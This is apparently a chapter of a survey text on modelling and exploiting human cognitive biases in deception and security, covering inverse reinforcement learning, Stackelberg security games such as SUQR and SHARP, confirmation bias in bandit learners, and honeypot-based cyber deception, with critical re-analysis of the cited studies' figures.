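The targets respond differently to the truth. The table gives each target's chance of taking A under the logit choice rule, with $\beta=5$ in the first two columns of figures. In the last column, the target hears no correction but chooses more carefully, with $\beta=10$.

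| Target | At first | After hearing the true probability | Choosing more carefully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values, random error only | 27% | 27% | 12% |
| Biased | 78% | 78% | 93% |
| Misinformed | 82% | 27% | 95% |

As with the shop's lottery ticket, learning the truth corrects the false belief but not the bias. Random error alone never makes the worse action more likely than the better one.

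The test works only if the target trusts the correction. The misinformed target switches to B once it believes the probability is below 0.12, so its estimate has to move more than 60 per cent of the way from 0.15 to 0.1. A target who distrusts the speaker and moves only halfway will still prefer A and will look biased.

A target who simply enjoys gambling will look biased too, unless the observer already knows that it wants only money.

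### Writing a bias into the control framework

Ornik and Topcu's framework can include biases because it barely restricts how the observer's beliefs change. In their bank example, the police switch to a bank that the robber approaches with a total probability of $p=0.1$. Suppose the police also have a confirmation bias and disregard a share $\kappa$ of the evidence against their current belief. Every switch goes against the current belief, so the bias replaces $p$ with $(1-\kappa)p$. With $\kappa=0.5$, the robber's average reward per step, roughly $10(1-p)/(2+p)$, rises from 4.3 to 4.6.

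This bias adds nothing to the state space, which still consists of the robber's position and the police's belief. It makes the police behave exactly like unbiased police who learn half as fast. The robber cannot tell which kind he faces, but he doesn't need to, because his best policy is the same against both.

Other biases need more states because they depend on more of the past. Someone who falls for the sunk-cost fallacy responds to how much she has already spent, so the deceiver must track her spending. With 100 positions, three beliefs and ten levels of spending, there are 3,000 states instead of 300. Beliefs that include degrees of confidence need even more states. Ornik and Topcu mention observers who hold a probability for every possible goal, which makes the belief space infinite. Even a target who only counts successes and failures for two actions can have any of 1,771 tallies after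 20 tries.

A bias in valuation needs a different extension, because Ornik and Topcu's observer takes no actions and so has nothing to value. Let the target be at position $x$ and follow a policy $\pi_u$ that depends on the deceiver's current action $u$. The probability that the target moves to $x'$ is then

$$M_u(x,x')=\sum_a\pi_u(x,a)\,T(x,a,x').$$

The deceiver faces an ordinary MDP in which the states are the target's positions and $M_u$ gives the transition probabilities. The bias is entirely inside $M_u$, so a target without memory again adds no states beyond its position. If the police in Wu and colleagues' model could move their patrols after every step the offender took, they could solve the problem backwards, one step at a time, with a Bellman equation. But they have to fix the patrol hours in advance, so the decisions at all the intersections depend on one another.

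All of this assumes that the deceiver knows the target's bias. If it doesn't, it can treat the bias as a hidden part of the state, as the robber does with a belief he can't see. This works only if different biases lead to different behaviour.

### Why behaviour does not reveal goals

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward function from behaviour. It needs a model of how people's wants lead to their actions, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that a complete model of this kind would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and psychology. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that without such a model, any goal fits any behaviour.

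A planner $p$, which contains all of a person's biases, turns a reward function $R$ into a policy, and a pair $(p,R)$ explains an observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. Any reward function can be part of such an explanation, because there is a planner that ignores its input and always returns $\pi$. The observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching her for longer can't narrow down $R$.

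One would normally reject such a planner as contrived and look for the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. For a person who takes action A, three absurd explanations are very short:

- She wants nothing, and she takes A by reflex.
- She values taking A for its own sake, and she is perfectly rational.
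- She values not taking A, and she always does the opposite of what she wants.

Each of these absurd explanations needs only a description of her behaviour and a few extra lines. A sensible explanation must also contain that description, because applying its planner to its reward function reproduces her behaviour. So no explanation can be much shorter than the absurd ones. A sensible one will probably be longer, since it has to specify details such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate and why the effect on wine is weaker.

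Choosing the simplest explanation also doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite. If a planner and a reward function explain her behaviour, so do a planner that minimises reward and the same reward function with its sign reversed, and the program for the second pair is hardly longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge a weakness in their argument. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. They exclude such languages as unreasonable but do not define exactly what makes a language reasonable. Their claim that sensible explanations are longer is also a conjecture, supported by informal arguments. The part of the argument about reversed goals does not depend on that conjecture.

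### Who needs to know the goal

A deceiver often doesn't need to know the target's goal. A casino that knows how its customers respond to every game and every notice about the odds can set its prices without knowing whether they misjudge the odds or enjoy playing, but someone who wants to protect the customers needs to know which is true.

Armstrong and Mindermann's definition of manipulation illustrates this problem. A machine overrides a person's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her own behaviour leads to high regret, meaning that she gets much less of what she wants than she could have. The definition covers both biases and false beliefs. In the example with A and B, the regret is 0.2 if the target wants only money, and zero if the pleasure of the gamble is worth at least 0.2 to it. A program that shows people manipulative advertisements could likewise infer from their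 purchases that they like the products.

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the definition has no natural baseline. Under it, a machine that could have made a person perfectly rational but didn't also counts as overriding her goals.

### Assumptions that narrow the possibilities

People judge each other's goals and mistakes every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as reasonable, and that these assumptions can't come from observation alone. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested some such assumptions on simulated agents in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*.

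They assume that an agent plans the same way in similar tasks, so that a bias found in one task carries over to the next. This doesn't rule out the reversed goal, because an agent could be minimising the opposite reward in every task. They therefore also assume either that the agent is close to optimal or that the observer already knows the reward in some tasks.

The agents moved around small mazes with seven rewarding or penalising squares. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each type also had a noisy version. Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate an agent's planning, used the network to infer the agent's reward, and then planned optimally for the inferred reward. The table shows the share of the highest possible true reward that these plans earned, averaged over the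 12 types of agent.

| What the method assumed or learned | Share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed that the agent was perfectly rational | 67% |
| Assumed that it was rational apart from noise | 80% |
| Learned its planning from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learned planning and rewards together, starting from a rational planner | 86% |
| The same, without the rational starting point | 3% |

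Learning the bias therefore beat both of the standard assumptions. Without the assumption of near-rationality or any known rewards, the inference collapsed, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result would suggest. (The appendix lists exactly 2.6 per cent for each of the 12 types, so the inferred rewards may not have depended on the agents' behaviour at all.)

The version that collapsed had learned almost nothing about the goal, but it was better at predicting what agents would do. For the rational agent, it correctly predicted 72 per cent of the moves in new mazes, compared with 64 per cent for the version with the rational starting point. A deceiver who only wanted to forecast behaviour would therefore have preferred the collapsed version.

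The neural network was also a poor planner, and this lost more reward than learning the bias gained. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planner and assumed the agents were rational, they recovered between 88 and 99 per cent of the reward for the six types of agent without noise, more than either learning method did. They suggest that an agent who eventually reaches the best square reveals where that square is, whatever the agent's bias. The exact planner recovered only 9 per cent for two of the noisy types. In these mazes, mistaking noise for intention reduced the reward far more than overlooking a bias did. The study used no human data.

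### Temptation, ignorance or taste

Another approach is to assume a short list of possible biases and calculate how probable each explanation is. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* does this for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, a bias in which a reward $t$ steps away counts for $1/(1+kt)$ of its value. People with this bias make plans and then abandon them when a temptation is close. The method calculates

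$$P(\theta\mid a_{0:T})\propto P(a_{0:T}\mid\theta)\,P(\theta),$$

where $a_{0:T}$ is the observed sequence of actions and $\theta$ describes an agent by its beliefs, its preferences, its type and strength of discounting, and its noise. The restriction to this family of agents, along with the prior probabilities $P(\theta)$, takes the place of the missing evidence about goals.

In one test, an agent ate at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian cafe once. On the trip to the cafe, it took a longer route that avoided the donut shop. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe, since an agent who wanted donuts would have had no reason for the detour. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54 per cent thought it preferred the cafe. The paper gives this figure a 95 per cent margin of 7 points, but with 50 answers that is about one standard error. The correct margin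 is about 14 points, so the result is compatible with an even split. It still shows that many people don't simply infer a preference from the more frequent choice.

People's explanations of the agent's behaviour depended on what they knew about it. One group of 120 knew that the agent had accurate information and had seen it go to the cafe before. They rated temptation as the best explanation, both for an agent that stopped at the donut shop on the way to the cafe and for one that made the detour. Participants who didn't know what the agent knew or liked more often explained similar routes by a false belief, such as thinking that a noodle shop was still open, or by a simple preference. The experiment compared the model with human opinion and had no independent measure of the truth, so it is better evidence that people share the model's assumptions than that those assumptions are correct.

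Even a known bias can leave the goal uncertain. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym membership that costs 1. Exercising costs another 16 in effort and brings a benefit of 30 one step later. With hyperbolic discounting and $k=1$, joining and exercising looks worthwhile from home:

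$$-1-\frac{16}{2}+\frac{30}{3}=1.$$

Once the customer has joined, exercising looks like a loss, at $-16+30/2=-1$, so she goes home. A gym can profit from customers like her without telling them anything false.

Skalse and Abate prove that, for people who discount in this way, behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information about the reward function to determine the best policy, even with unlimited data and a correct model of the bias. It is also unclear what "best" means here, because the customer at home and the customer at the gym disagree about whether she should exercise, and the reward function alone does not settle which of them is right.

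Knowing a person's bias can also make her goal easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person keeps away from a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards she prefers, so her path doesn't show which one she wants. An overly optimistic person risks the hole and heads for the reward she likes better.

### A bias that looks like a different world

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ask a narrower question. They take it for granted that a user wants successes, and ask whether someone who sees only the user's actions can tell if the user is biased. The user repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates and learns from the results. An unbiased user sees every result correctly. A user with a "static" bias perceives a success as a success with probability $u$ and a failure as a success with probability $v$. An option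 with true success rate $\mu_k$ then appears to succeed at the rate

$$\nu_k=u\mu_k+v(1-\mu_k).$$

If the true rates are 0.5 and 0.3, with $u=0.9$ and $v=0.2$, then the apparent rates are 0.55 and 0.41. An unbiased user whose true rates were 0.55 and 0.41 would receive the same stream of apparent results and behave the same way. An observer who doesn't know the true rates can only guess which of the two users it is watching, however long it watches.

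The same formula describes an unbiased user whose feedback a deceiver has falsified at these rates, so this bias and this kind of reward poisoning lead the user to act in the same way.

The theorem's implications for deception are limited in two ways. First, as long as $u$ is greater than $v$, the better option still appears better, so the bias slows learning but doesn't make the user settle on the wrong option. Second, a deceiver who sets the odds knows the true rates, and so, unlike the observer in the theorem, can rule out the possibility that the user is unbiased but in a different world.

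Confirmation bias is more harmful. In the model of Biechy and colleagues, the user notices every success, but the probability of noticing a failure is at most $C(1-m)^q$, where $m$ is the success rate the user expects and $C$ and $q$ are constants, with $q$ above 1. The more success the user expects from an option, the fewer of its failures the user notices. Biechy and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the user's initial beliefs, such a user has a positive probability of choosing an inferior option forever, even though all the feedback is accurate. It is not known whether an observer could detect this bias just by watching.

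An observer who can interfere has a better chance of detecting confirmation bias. The observer uses reward poisoning to make the user's favoured option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a user with confirmation bias overlooks the failures and continues to choose it. If the user is already confident enough, the observer can make the probability of a wrong verdict as small as they like by making the run of failures long enough.

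The run of failures may have to be very long. Take $C=1$ and $q=2$, and let the observer accept a 10 per cent chance of error. The guarantee then applies to a user who started with no opinion and has since seen 59 successes and no failures. If the only other option is untried, an unbiased user still chooses the old favourite with probability $60/(61+n)$ after $n$ forced failures. This probability falls to 10 per cent after 539 failures in a row.

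## Which model of bias predicts human players in security games

Biases are easier to study when an experimenter sets the odds and prizes, tells players what they are, and pays them their winnings. To find out which model of human error a defender should plan for, researchers have run such experiments with hundreds of people playing the attacker in security games.

### Guards, sites and attackers

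In a Stackelberg security game, a defender has too few guards for the sites she must protect. She commits to a random allocation that guards site $i$ with probability $x_i$. The attacker sees these probabilities, but not where the guards will be on the day, and picks one site. He gains a reward $R_i$ if it has no guard and receives a penalty $P_i$, a negative number, if it has one. The site is therefore worth

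$$U_i=(1-x_i)\,R_i+x_i\,P_i$$

to him on average. The defender's expected result has the same form, with her own gains and losses. (The papers call the sites "targets", but here the target is the attacker.) He has correct information about the odds, so a false belief about them cannot explain his mistakes.

Suppose the defender has one guard for two sites. At site A, the attacker gains 8 if his attack succeeds and loses 2 if it fails. At site B, he gains 2 or loses 8. The defender loses 4 if an attack on A succeeds, 10 if an attack on B succeeds, and nothing if the attack fails. The table shows her expected loss under four plans against three kinds of attacker. One is rational, and another follows prospect theory with the parameters from the earlier examples. The third values both sites correctly but chooses by the logit rule with $\beta=0.55$.

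| What the defender plans for | Chance of a guard at A | Loss to a rational attacker | Loss to a prospect-theory attacker | Loss to a noisy attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational attacker | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 4.18 |
| Prospect-theory attacker | 0.88 | 8.80 | 0.48 | 6.36 |
| Noisy attacker | 0.57 | 1.72 | 1.72 | 2.01 |
| The worst choice he could make | 0.29 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.86 |

The first plan makes A worth 0.1 to the attacker and B worth −0.1. A rational attacker goes to A, where the guard usually is. But the two values are so close that a slightly careless attacker goes to B, which is usually unguarded, almost half the time. The plan that exploits prospect theory depends even more on its model of the attacker, earning the best result in the table if the theory is right and two of the worst if it is wrong.

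### Prospect theory against random error

*Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) tested such plans on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The game has three guards and eight gates, which are modelled on the terminals of Los Angeles airport. Players saw how likely each gate was to be guarded, along with the prizes and penalties, then chose a gate to open. Each point was worth one cent, and players learned their results only at the end.

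The researchers fitted the models to choices from a first round, in which 80 people played 35 games. New players then faced ten defence plans for each of seven sets of prizes, with at least 80 people playing each game. The main measure was the defender's average expected result, given the gates that people chose.

The plans based on the logit rule did best overall. They beat the prospect theory plan with Tversky and Kahneman's parameters in all seven sets, and the one with parameters fitted to the players in six. They also beat the plan that assumes a rational attacker in six. Cobra, an older method that allows for an anchoring bias in how attackers read the guard probabilities, did clearly worse than the logit plans in five.

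The paper lists every guard probability and the share of players who chose each gate, so it is possible to compare what each plan should have earned with what it did earn. For the first set of prizes, the defender's results in points per game are:

| Attacker the plan assumes | Expected result against that attacker | Result against the players |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | 2.7 | −1.6 |
| Follows prospect theory | 4.1 | −0.8 |
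| Follows the logit rule ($\beta=0.76$) | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The rational plan made every gate worth between 1.6 and 1.7 points to the attacker and depended on him picking the one that suited the defender, but only 23 per cent of players did. The largest group, 36 per cent, opened a gate with a prize of just 2 points and a 7 per cent chance of a guard. The predicted payoff to the defender was much lower under the logit plan, but it was accurate.

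The prospect-theory model assumes that everyone picks the gate with the highest perceived value, while the logit model spreads its predictions over all the gates. Comparing the two tests the valuation and the randomness together, so these results don't show that the players valued the gates correctly. Comparing only the gate that each model ranks first is fairer to prospect theory. Players chose prospect theory's top gate 29 per cent of the time and the gate with the highest expected value 33 per cent of the time, so prospect theory still does worse, but the difference is small. A direct test would put prospect-theory values into the logit rule, which Yang and colleagues did not do.

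One version of the prospect-theory plan guards against any choice close to the best one. With Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, this version narrowed the gap, and one of the logit plans was clearly better in only four of the seven sets. With the fitted parameters, it made little difference.

The fitted value of $\gamma$ in the weighting curve was 0.6, almost exactly Tversky and Kahneman's 0.61. This match is weaker confirmation of their curve than it seems, because the search allowed only values below 1, which ruled out finding that players give small probabilities too little weight.

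Yang and colleagues also found that players favoured the gate least likely to be guarded more than its value justified, a systematic error that the logit rule does not account for. A modified rule multiplies the odds of choosing that gate by about 2.2. In a further test with 80 people and four new sets of prizes, planning for this preference clearly helped in the two sets where the defender stood to lose a lot at the least guarded gate. More than 10 per cent of players chose that gate under the ordinary logit plans, and nobody did once the defender guarded it better.

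### A score instead of an expected value

In *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (2012), Pita, John and colleagues proposed MATCH, an alternative to the logit plans that uses no model of human choice. It assumes attackers will sometimes choose badly, and limits the defender's loss from each bad choice to a fixed multiple of the attacker's own loss. MATCH beat the logit plans across more than 100 sets of prizes, even though the researchers had tuned the logit model to a good deal of data and had not tuned MATCH.

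Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, responded by keeping the logit rule and replacing the expected value in it. Their model, subjective-utility quantal response (SUQR), gives each site the score

$$\hat U_i=w_1x_i+w_2R_i+w_3P_i,$$

and the probability of attacking a site is proportional to $e^{\hat U_i}$. This is a strange formula by the standards of decision theory, because it adds the probability to the prizes when it should multiply them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people may choose by simple rules of this kind.

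They estimated the weights from 33 people who each played ten games, and got −9.85 for the guard probability, 0.37 for the reward and 0.15 for the penalty. Raising the chance of a guard by 10 percentage points therefore deters a player as much as cutting the reward by 2.7 points, whatever the stakes. For a rational player, the same increase would lower the expected value by half a point at the gate with the 2-point prize, and by 1.7 points at a gate where he could win 10 or lose 7. A point of penalty also counts for less than half as much as a point of reward. Loss aversion predicts the opposite, although the large weight on the guard probability may already include a dislike of being caught.

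In a statistical test on 100 other sets of prizes, the players' choices were compatible with SUQR's predictions in 51 per cent of cases and with the plain logit model's in 8 per cent. Adding the defender's payoffs to SUQR's score lowered its figure to 44 per cent.

In Yang and colleagues' first set of prizes, SUQR with these weights predicts the choice of the popular gate better than the plain logit rule does. That gate had a 7 per cent chance of a guard, and 36 per cent of players chose it. SUQR predicts 46 per cent, and the logit rule predicts about 13. But SUQR also predicts that only 2 per cent will choose the gate that the defender wanted them to choose, when 23 per cent did.

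Nguyen and colleagues then compared defence plans based on SUQR with plans from MATCH, using 22 sets of prizes. The last two columns give the number of sets in which one did better than the other by a statistically significant margin.

| Players and game | SUQR better | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 sites | 13 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 sites | 6 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 sites, old weights | 8 | 3 |
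| Online workers, 24 sites, new weights | 11 | 1 |

The 27 experts were current or former members of an Israeli intelligence unit. They chose somewhat more rationally than the online workers, but the SUQR plan still beat the plan that assumed a rational attacker in all 22 sets. The difference was statistically significant in 19 of them.

Much of SUQR's advantage over MATCH comes from the score. When Nguyen and colleagues built the score into MATCH and tuned it, SUQR won only five sets to MATCH's three. They had chosen the 22 sets so that the methods would recommend different plans, which makes differences easier to detect but overstates how often the choice of model matters.

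The departure from expected value that SUQR describes is not necessarily a bias. A player who dislikes getting caught for reasons beyond the lost points would also prefer lightly guarded gates.

### The shape of the weighting curve

Kar, Fang and colleagues, in *A Game of Thrones* (2015), ran a longer experiment in which online workers played poachers. Each player chose one of 25 cells in a park to set a snare for a hippopotamus, while nine rangers protected nine of the cells. A map used colours from green to red to show the chance of meeting a ranger, and players could see the exact probability, reward and penalty for each cell. They played five rounds over several weeks. After each round, the researchers refitted the model they were testing and used it to plan the next defence. Each combination of model and animal layout had its own group of players, and an average of 38 people per group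 finished all five rounds.

When Kar and colleagues fitted SUQR to the first round, the weight on the guard probability was positive (2.9 for one layout of animals and 1.4 for another), which would mean that rangers attracted poachers. But the players had avoided the most heavily guarded cells, and attacked cells with moderate protection as well as those with very little. A defender who believed the positive weight would stop randomising and leave some cells permanently unguarded.

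Kar and colleagues' explanation is that people do not respond to probability in a straight line. They replaced $x$ in the score with

$$f(x)=\frac{\delta x^{\gamma}}{\delta x^{\gamma}+(1-x)^{\gamma}}.$$

The curve is shaped like an inverted S when $\gamma$ is below 1, as in prospect theory, and like an ordinary S when $\gamma$ is above 1. An ordinary S gives small probabilities too little weight and large ones too much. The fitted curves were S-shaped, and the weight on the guard probability became negative, as common sense requires. One fit gave $\gamma=1.6$ and $\delta=1.2$. The table compares that curve with the prospect-theory formula at $\gamma=0.6$.

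| True probability | Weight in prospect theory | Weight in Kar and colleagues' fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.98 |

The players treated a small risk of meeting a ranger as almost no risk and a large one as near certainty, the opposite of what prospect theory predicts. This S-shaped curve of perceived against actual risk appeared with all four layouts of animals and changed little from round to round. Kar and colleagues also cite three earlier studies that found S-shaped curves.

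The two columns measure slightly different things, however. In prospect theory the weight multiplies a prize, whereas in this model the curve enters a sum with its own free coefficient, so it only describes how strongly different levels of protection deter people. Players who avoided the red cells and ignored the differences between the green ones would produce much the same curve without misjudging any probability.

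Abbasi and colleagues found the same reversal in a quite different game, in which online workers collected stars from six metro stations while two officers patrolled. Players knew what share of the time an officer spent at each station, but not the order of the patrols. A player who met an officer got no stars at that station but faced no other penalty. Players could visit many stations, but each visit had a 10 per cent chance of ending the game, which gave them a reason to choose every move carefully.

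Abbasi and colleagues compared ten models. Versions of SUQR clearly outperformed the plain logit rule, and adding prospect theory's functions to SUQR improved its predictions further. The results support the idea that people distort probabilities, but not prospect theory's account of how they do it. Fear of a fine can't explain the result, because the game had no penalties.

The patrol model of Wu and colleagues relies on the prospect-theory curve, which leads the target in their two-action example to prefer the worse action, $a$. With Kar and colleagues' curve and the same value function, $a$ has a perceived value of 1.94 and $b$ one of 2.44, so the target chooses the better action, $b$, and the police have no reversal to exploit. A curve fitted to the risk of getting caught may not apply to the chance of a reward, but the evidence from people who play offenders points against the shape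 that Wu and colleagues assume.

### Attackers who learn

A model called SHARP performed best in Kar and colleagues' comparison of defence plans. SHARP adds memory to SUQR, so cells that resemble those where attacks succeeded become more attractive, and cells that resemble those where attacks failed become less so. It gives this experience little weight in early rounds, when the defender has seen how players respond to only a few levels of protection.

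This addition is based on the finding that, on average, 75 per cent of players who had succeeded chose a similar cell in the next round, compared with 52 per cent of those who had failed. Part of the difference may come from habit. Players who always pick safe cells succeed more often, and they keep picking safe cells whether or not they learn from success.

SHARP gave the defender better results than every other model in every round after the first. Its advantage was greatest in round two, when the other models had learned too much from too little data. On one layout in that round, the defender averaged −0.1 with SHARP, −0.18 with a cautious plan that used no model of the attacker, and −5.26 with SUQR plus the weighting curve. All the SUQR variants tested included the curve, so SHARP's better results are evidence for its treatment of experience, not for the curve's S shape.

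Abbasi and colleagues likewise report, in a follow-up on opportunistic crime, that SUQR predicts better when it includes past successes and failures.

Experience matters even more when attackers do not know the odds. In *Evaluating Models of Human Behavior in an Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (2019), Gutierrez, Černý and colleagues had 304 online workers attack a computer network over 50 rounds. The workers saw the reward and penalty for each of five machines but had to find out for themselves which ones the defender tended to turn into decoys.

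Human players averaged 612 of a possible 750 points against a defence that never changed. They averaged 248 against a fixed random defence, where always attacking the best machine would have earned about 447. An algorithm that kept adjusting the decoys held them to 173, although it contained no model of human psychology. Even a perfect reasoner would need some rounds to find the best machine, so the roughly 200-point gap against the random defence is not a measure of bias.

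The two models that best reproduced the players' behaviour were both models of learning, and neither needed a distorted probability curve to do so. One keeps a range of estimates for each machine and chooses using a random draw from them. The other chooses based on remembered results and imitates human memory, including its tendency to favour recent events.

### Wildlife protection

These models are used to plan ranger patrols. The Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS) began with a version of SUQR that estimates separate weights for each attack, to allow for differences between poachers. In Kar and colleagues' experiment, that version, with the weighting curve added, did worst of all the models on both layouts where they tested it. Early mistakes do more harm in a real park than in an experiment, because a round can last weeks or months, any animals killed are a permanent loss,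 and rangers may stop trusting a program that starts badly.

The same researchers later ran the experiment at Bukit Barisan Selatan National Park in Indonesia with wildlife security experts as the attackers, and SHARP again performed best. The experts know far more about poaching than online workers do. But they too were playing a game, and a model that predicts their play may not predict the behavior of someone who risks prison or depends on the catch.

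## Confirmation bias in deceived attackers

Players in most of these games see the exact chance of meeting a guard. An intruder in a computer network must infer what the defender is doing from what he finds there, and the defender can plant false evidence. Confirmation bias may then make the intruder cling to a wrong first impression. In *Modeling Cognitive Biases in Decision-Theoretic Planning for Active Cyber Deception*, Shinde and Doshi (2024) include this bias as a formula in their model of the attacker's beliefs. In *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception*, Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) instead build a model of memory, and something like the bias appears when they run it.

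### Beliefs about the other side's beliefs

The attacker and defender in Shinde and Doshi's model reason about each other, unlike Ornik and Topcu's police, who only followed a fixed rule. Modeling this reasoning calls for an interactive POMDP. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent can't see the state and keeps a probability for each state it might be in. In an interactive POMDP, the agent also keeps probabilities for different models of the other agent. Each model describes what the other agent can do, what it wants and what it believes.

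Let $b(x,m)$ be the probability that the agent gives to state $x$ and model $m$ together. Leaving the agent's own action out of the notation, an observation $o$ changes it to

$$b'(x',m')\propto\sum_{x,m}b(x,m)\sum_{a}P(a\mid m)\,T(x,a,x')\,P(o\mid x',a)\,P(m'\mid m,x',a),$$

where $a$ is the other agent's action. To find $P(a\mid m)$, the agent solves the other agent's decision problem as model $m$ describes it. The last factor predicts how the other agent will revise its own beliefs.

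An agent's model of its opponent may include the opponent's model of the agent, so the nesting has to stop at some level. A level-0 agent doesn't model its opponent, a level-1 agent models a level-0 opponent, and so on. In Shinde and Doshi's simulations, the defender reasons at level 3 and the attacker at level 2. The defender can therefore choose moves by predicting how the attacker will misread them.

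### Two biases written as formulas

Suppose an attacker has broken into a machine that is either a critical system or a honeypot, a decoy that defenders set up to attract intruders. An active defender fights back only on a critical system, while a passive defender never fights back. The attacker initially considers the two types of machine equally likely, and the two types of defender equally likely. The attacker then learns that the machine is a honeypot and sees the defender do nothing. Both types of defender would do nothing on a honeypot, so a Bayesian attacker still gives each a probability of 0.5.

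The biased attacker doesn't distinguish honeypots from critical systems. He expects an active defender to do nothing half the time and a passive one to do nothing all the time, so his probability that the defender is active falls to

$$\frac{0.5\times0.5}{0.5\times0.5+0.5\times1}=\frac13.$$

He has explained by the defender's character what the situation explains, which is the fundamental attribution error.

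It is less clear that the attacker is biased. Shinde and Doshi say that he merges the two kinds of machine because he doesn't know that the network has honeypots. He reasons correctly from what he knows, and telling him about the honeypots would correct his mistake. By contrast, people can make the error psychologists describe even when they know the circumstances. Shinde and Doshi also argue that attackers could not easily turn the method against defenders, because it relies on the target's lack of knowledge.

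Their formula for confirmation bias, on the other hand, does describe a misjudgement of evidence. A Bayesian multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis $h$ by the likelihood of the observation. The biased attacker first raises the likelihood to a power. In simplified form,

$$b'(h)\propto P(o\mid h)^{\gamma}\,b(h),\qquad\gamma=\frac{1}{1+d},$$

where $d$ measures how far the observation is from what he predicted. If it is exactly what he predicted, $\gamma$ is 1 and he is a Bayesian. The more it surprises him, the less it counts.

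In Shinde and Doshi's example, the attribution error has already led the attacker to think the defender is probably passive. Active defenders can now plant decoy files on honeypots, and the attacker sees this defender plant them.

| | Probability that the defender is active | Probability that the defender is passive |
|---|---|---|
| Before the observation | 0.334 | 0.666 |
| After a Bayesian update | 0.739 | 0.261 |
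| After the biased update | 0.603 | 0.397 |

The Bayesian update multiplies the odds of an active defender by about 5.6, from 0.50 to 2.83, while the biased update multiplies them by only about 3.0. Since $5.6^{0.64}\approx3.0$, the attacker's exponent is about 0.64, which corresponds to a $d$ of about 0.56.

The Bayesian figure of 0.739 is odd. In the example as described, only an active defender plants decoys, so a Bayesian who clearly saw decoys being planted would be certain that the defender was active. The figure implies some noise that is missing from the example. Without noise, the bias would have no effect, because the likelihood under the passive hypothesis would be zero, and zero raised to any positive power is zero.

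In this simplified form, the bias also slows learning but doesn't stop it. The distance $d$ is at most 2, so $\gamma$ is at least 1/3, and three such observations move the attacker at least as far as one moves a Bayesian. By contrast, the user with confirmation bias in the model of Biechy and colleagues could overlook an option's failures forever.

### Simulated intruders on a honeypot

Shinde and Doshi ran 100 simulations for each of three attackers: a rational one, one with the attribution error, and one with both biases. The machine was always a honeypot, and the active defender wanted to keep the attacker busy there to learn his goal.

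The rational attacker recognised the honeypot and left after 2.37 steps on average. The attacker with both biases stayed for 6.26 steps. He looked for accounts, gained higher privileges, found the decoy data and altered it. The defender therefore saw four kinds of action, compared with 1.19 from the rational attacker.

Most of this difference probably comes from what the attackers knew. The rational attacker knew that honeypots existed and earned nothing for altering data on one. The biased attacker couldn't tell the machines apart and earned the full reward on either, so he had good reason to stay. The defender also behaved differently, because she expected the rational attacker to leave early and didn't plan how to keep him. The paper gives no average stay for an attacker with only the attribution error, so the contribution of confirmation bias is unknown.

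The paper does show how confirmation bias affected beliefs. When the attacker found valuable data, he should have suspected that an active defender had put it there. Along one sequence of actions, the probability of an active defender rose from 0.335 to 0.511 and then 0.557 without confirmation bias. With the bias, it rose from 0.339 to 0.366 and then 0.446. Because both updates follow the same sequence, the comparison doesn't show whether the bias would have changed what the attacker did.

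These results all come from simulations. Shinde and Doshi cite an experiment in which professional hackers showed signs of confirmation bias, but they didn't fit their formula to those or any other human data. The simulations show that a defender could exploit attackers who fit the formula, if such attackers exist.

### A warning that is sometimes false

Cranford and colleagues tested people with their Insider Attack Game, in which the player is an employee who tries to steal data from six computers while two security analysts each watch one. Every computer displays its reward, its penalty and the probability that an analyst is watching it. The player picks a computer and may then get a warning that someone is monitoring it. He can withdraw for zero points, or continue and win or lose points. After five practice trials, he plays four rounds of 25 trials, with new computers in each round.

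The warnings follow a scheme that Xu, Rabinovich, Dughmi and Tambe published in 2015. If an analyst is watching the computer, the player always gets a warning. If not, he gets a false warning with probability

$$q=\frac{m\,|P|}{(1-m)\,R},$$

where $m$ is the probability that an analyst is watching, $R$ is the reward and $P$ is the penalty. This makes attacking after a warning worth $mP+(1-m)qR=0$ on average, the same as withdrawing. The defender wants as many false warnings as possible, and any more than this would make it profitable to ignore them.

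One of the computers has a reward of 5, a penalty of 5 and a 36 per cent chance of an analyst. The formula gives $q=0.5625$, so the player gets a true warning 36 per cent of the time, a false one 36 per cent of the time and no warning 28 per cent of the time. Without warnings, attacking would earn an average of $0.64\times5-0.36\times5=1.4$ points. With warnings, a player who attacks only when he gets none earns $0.28\times5=1.4$. The scheme leaves his average score unchanged but cuts his attacks on unguarded computers by more than half.

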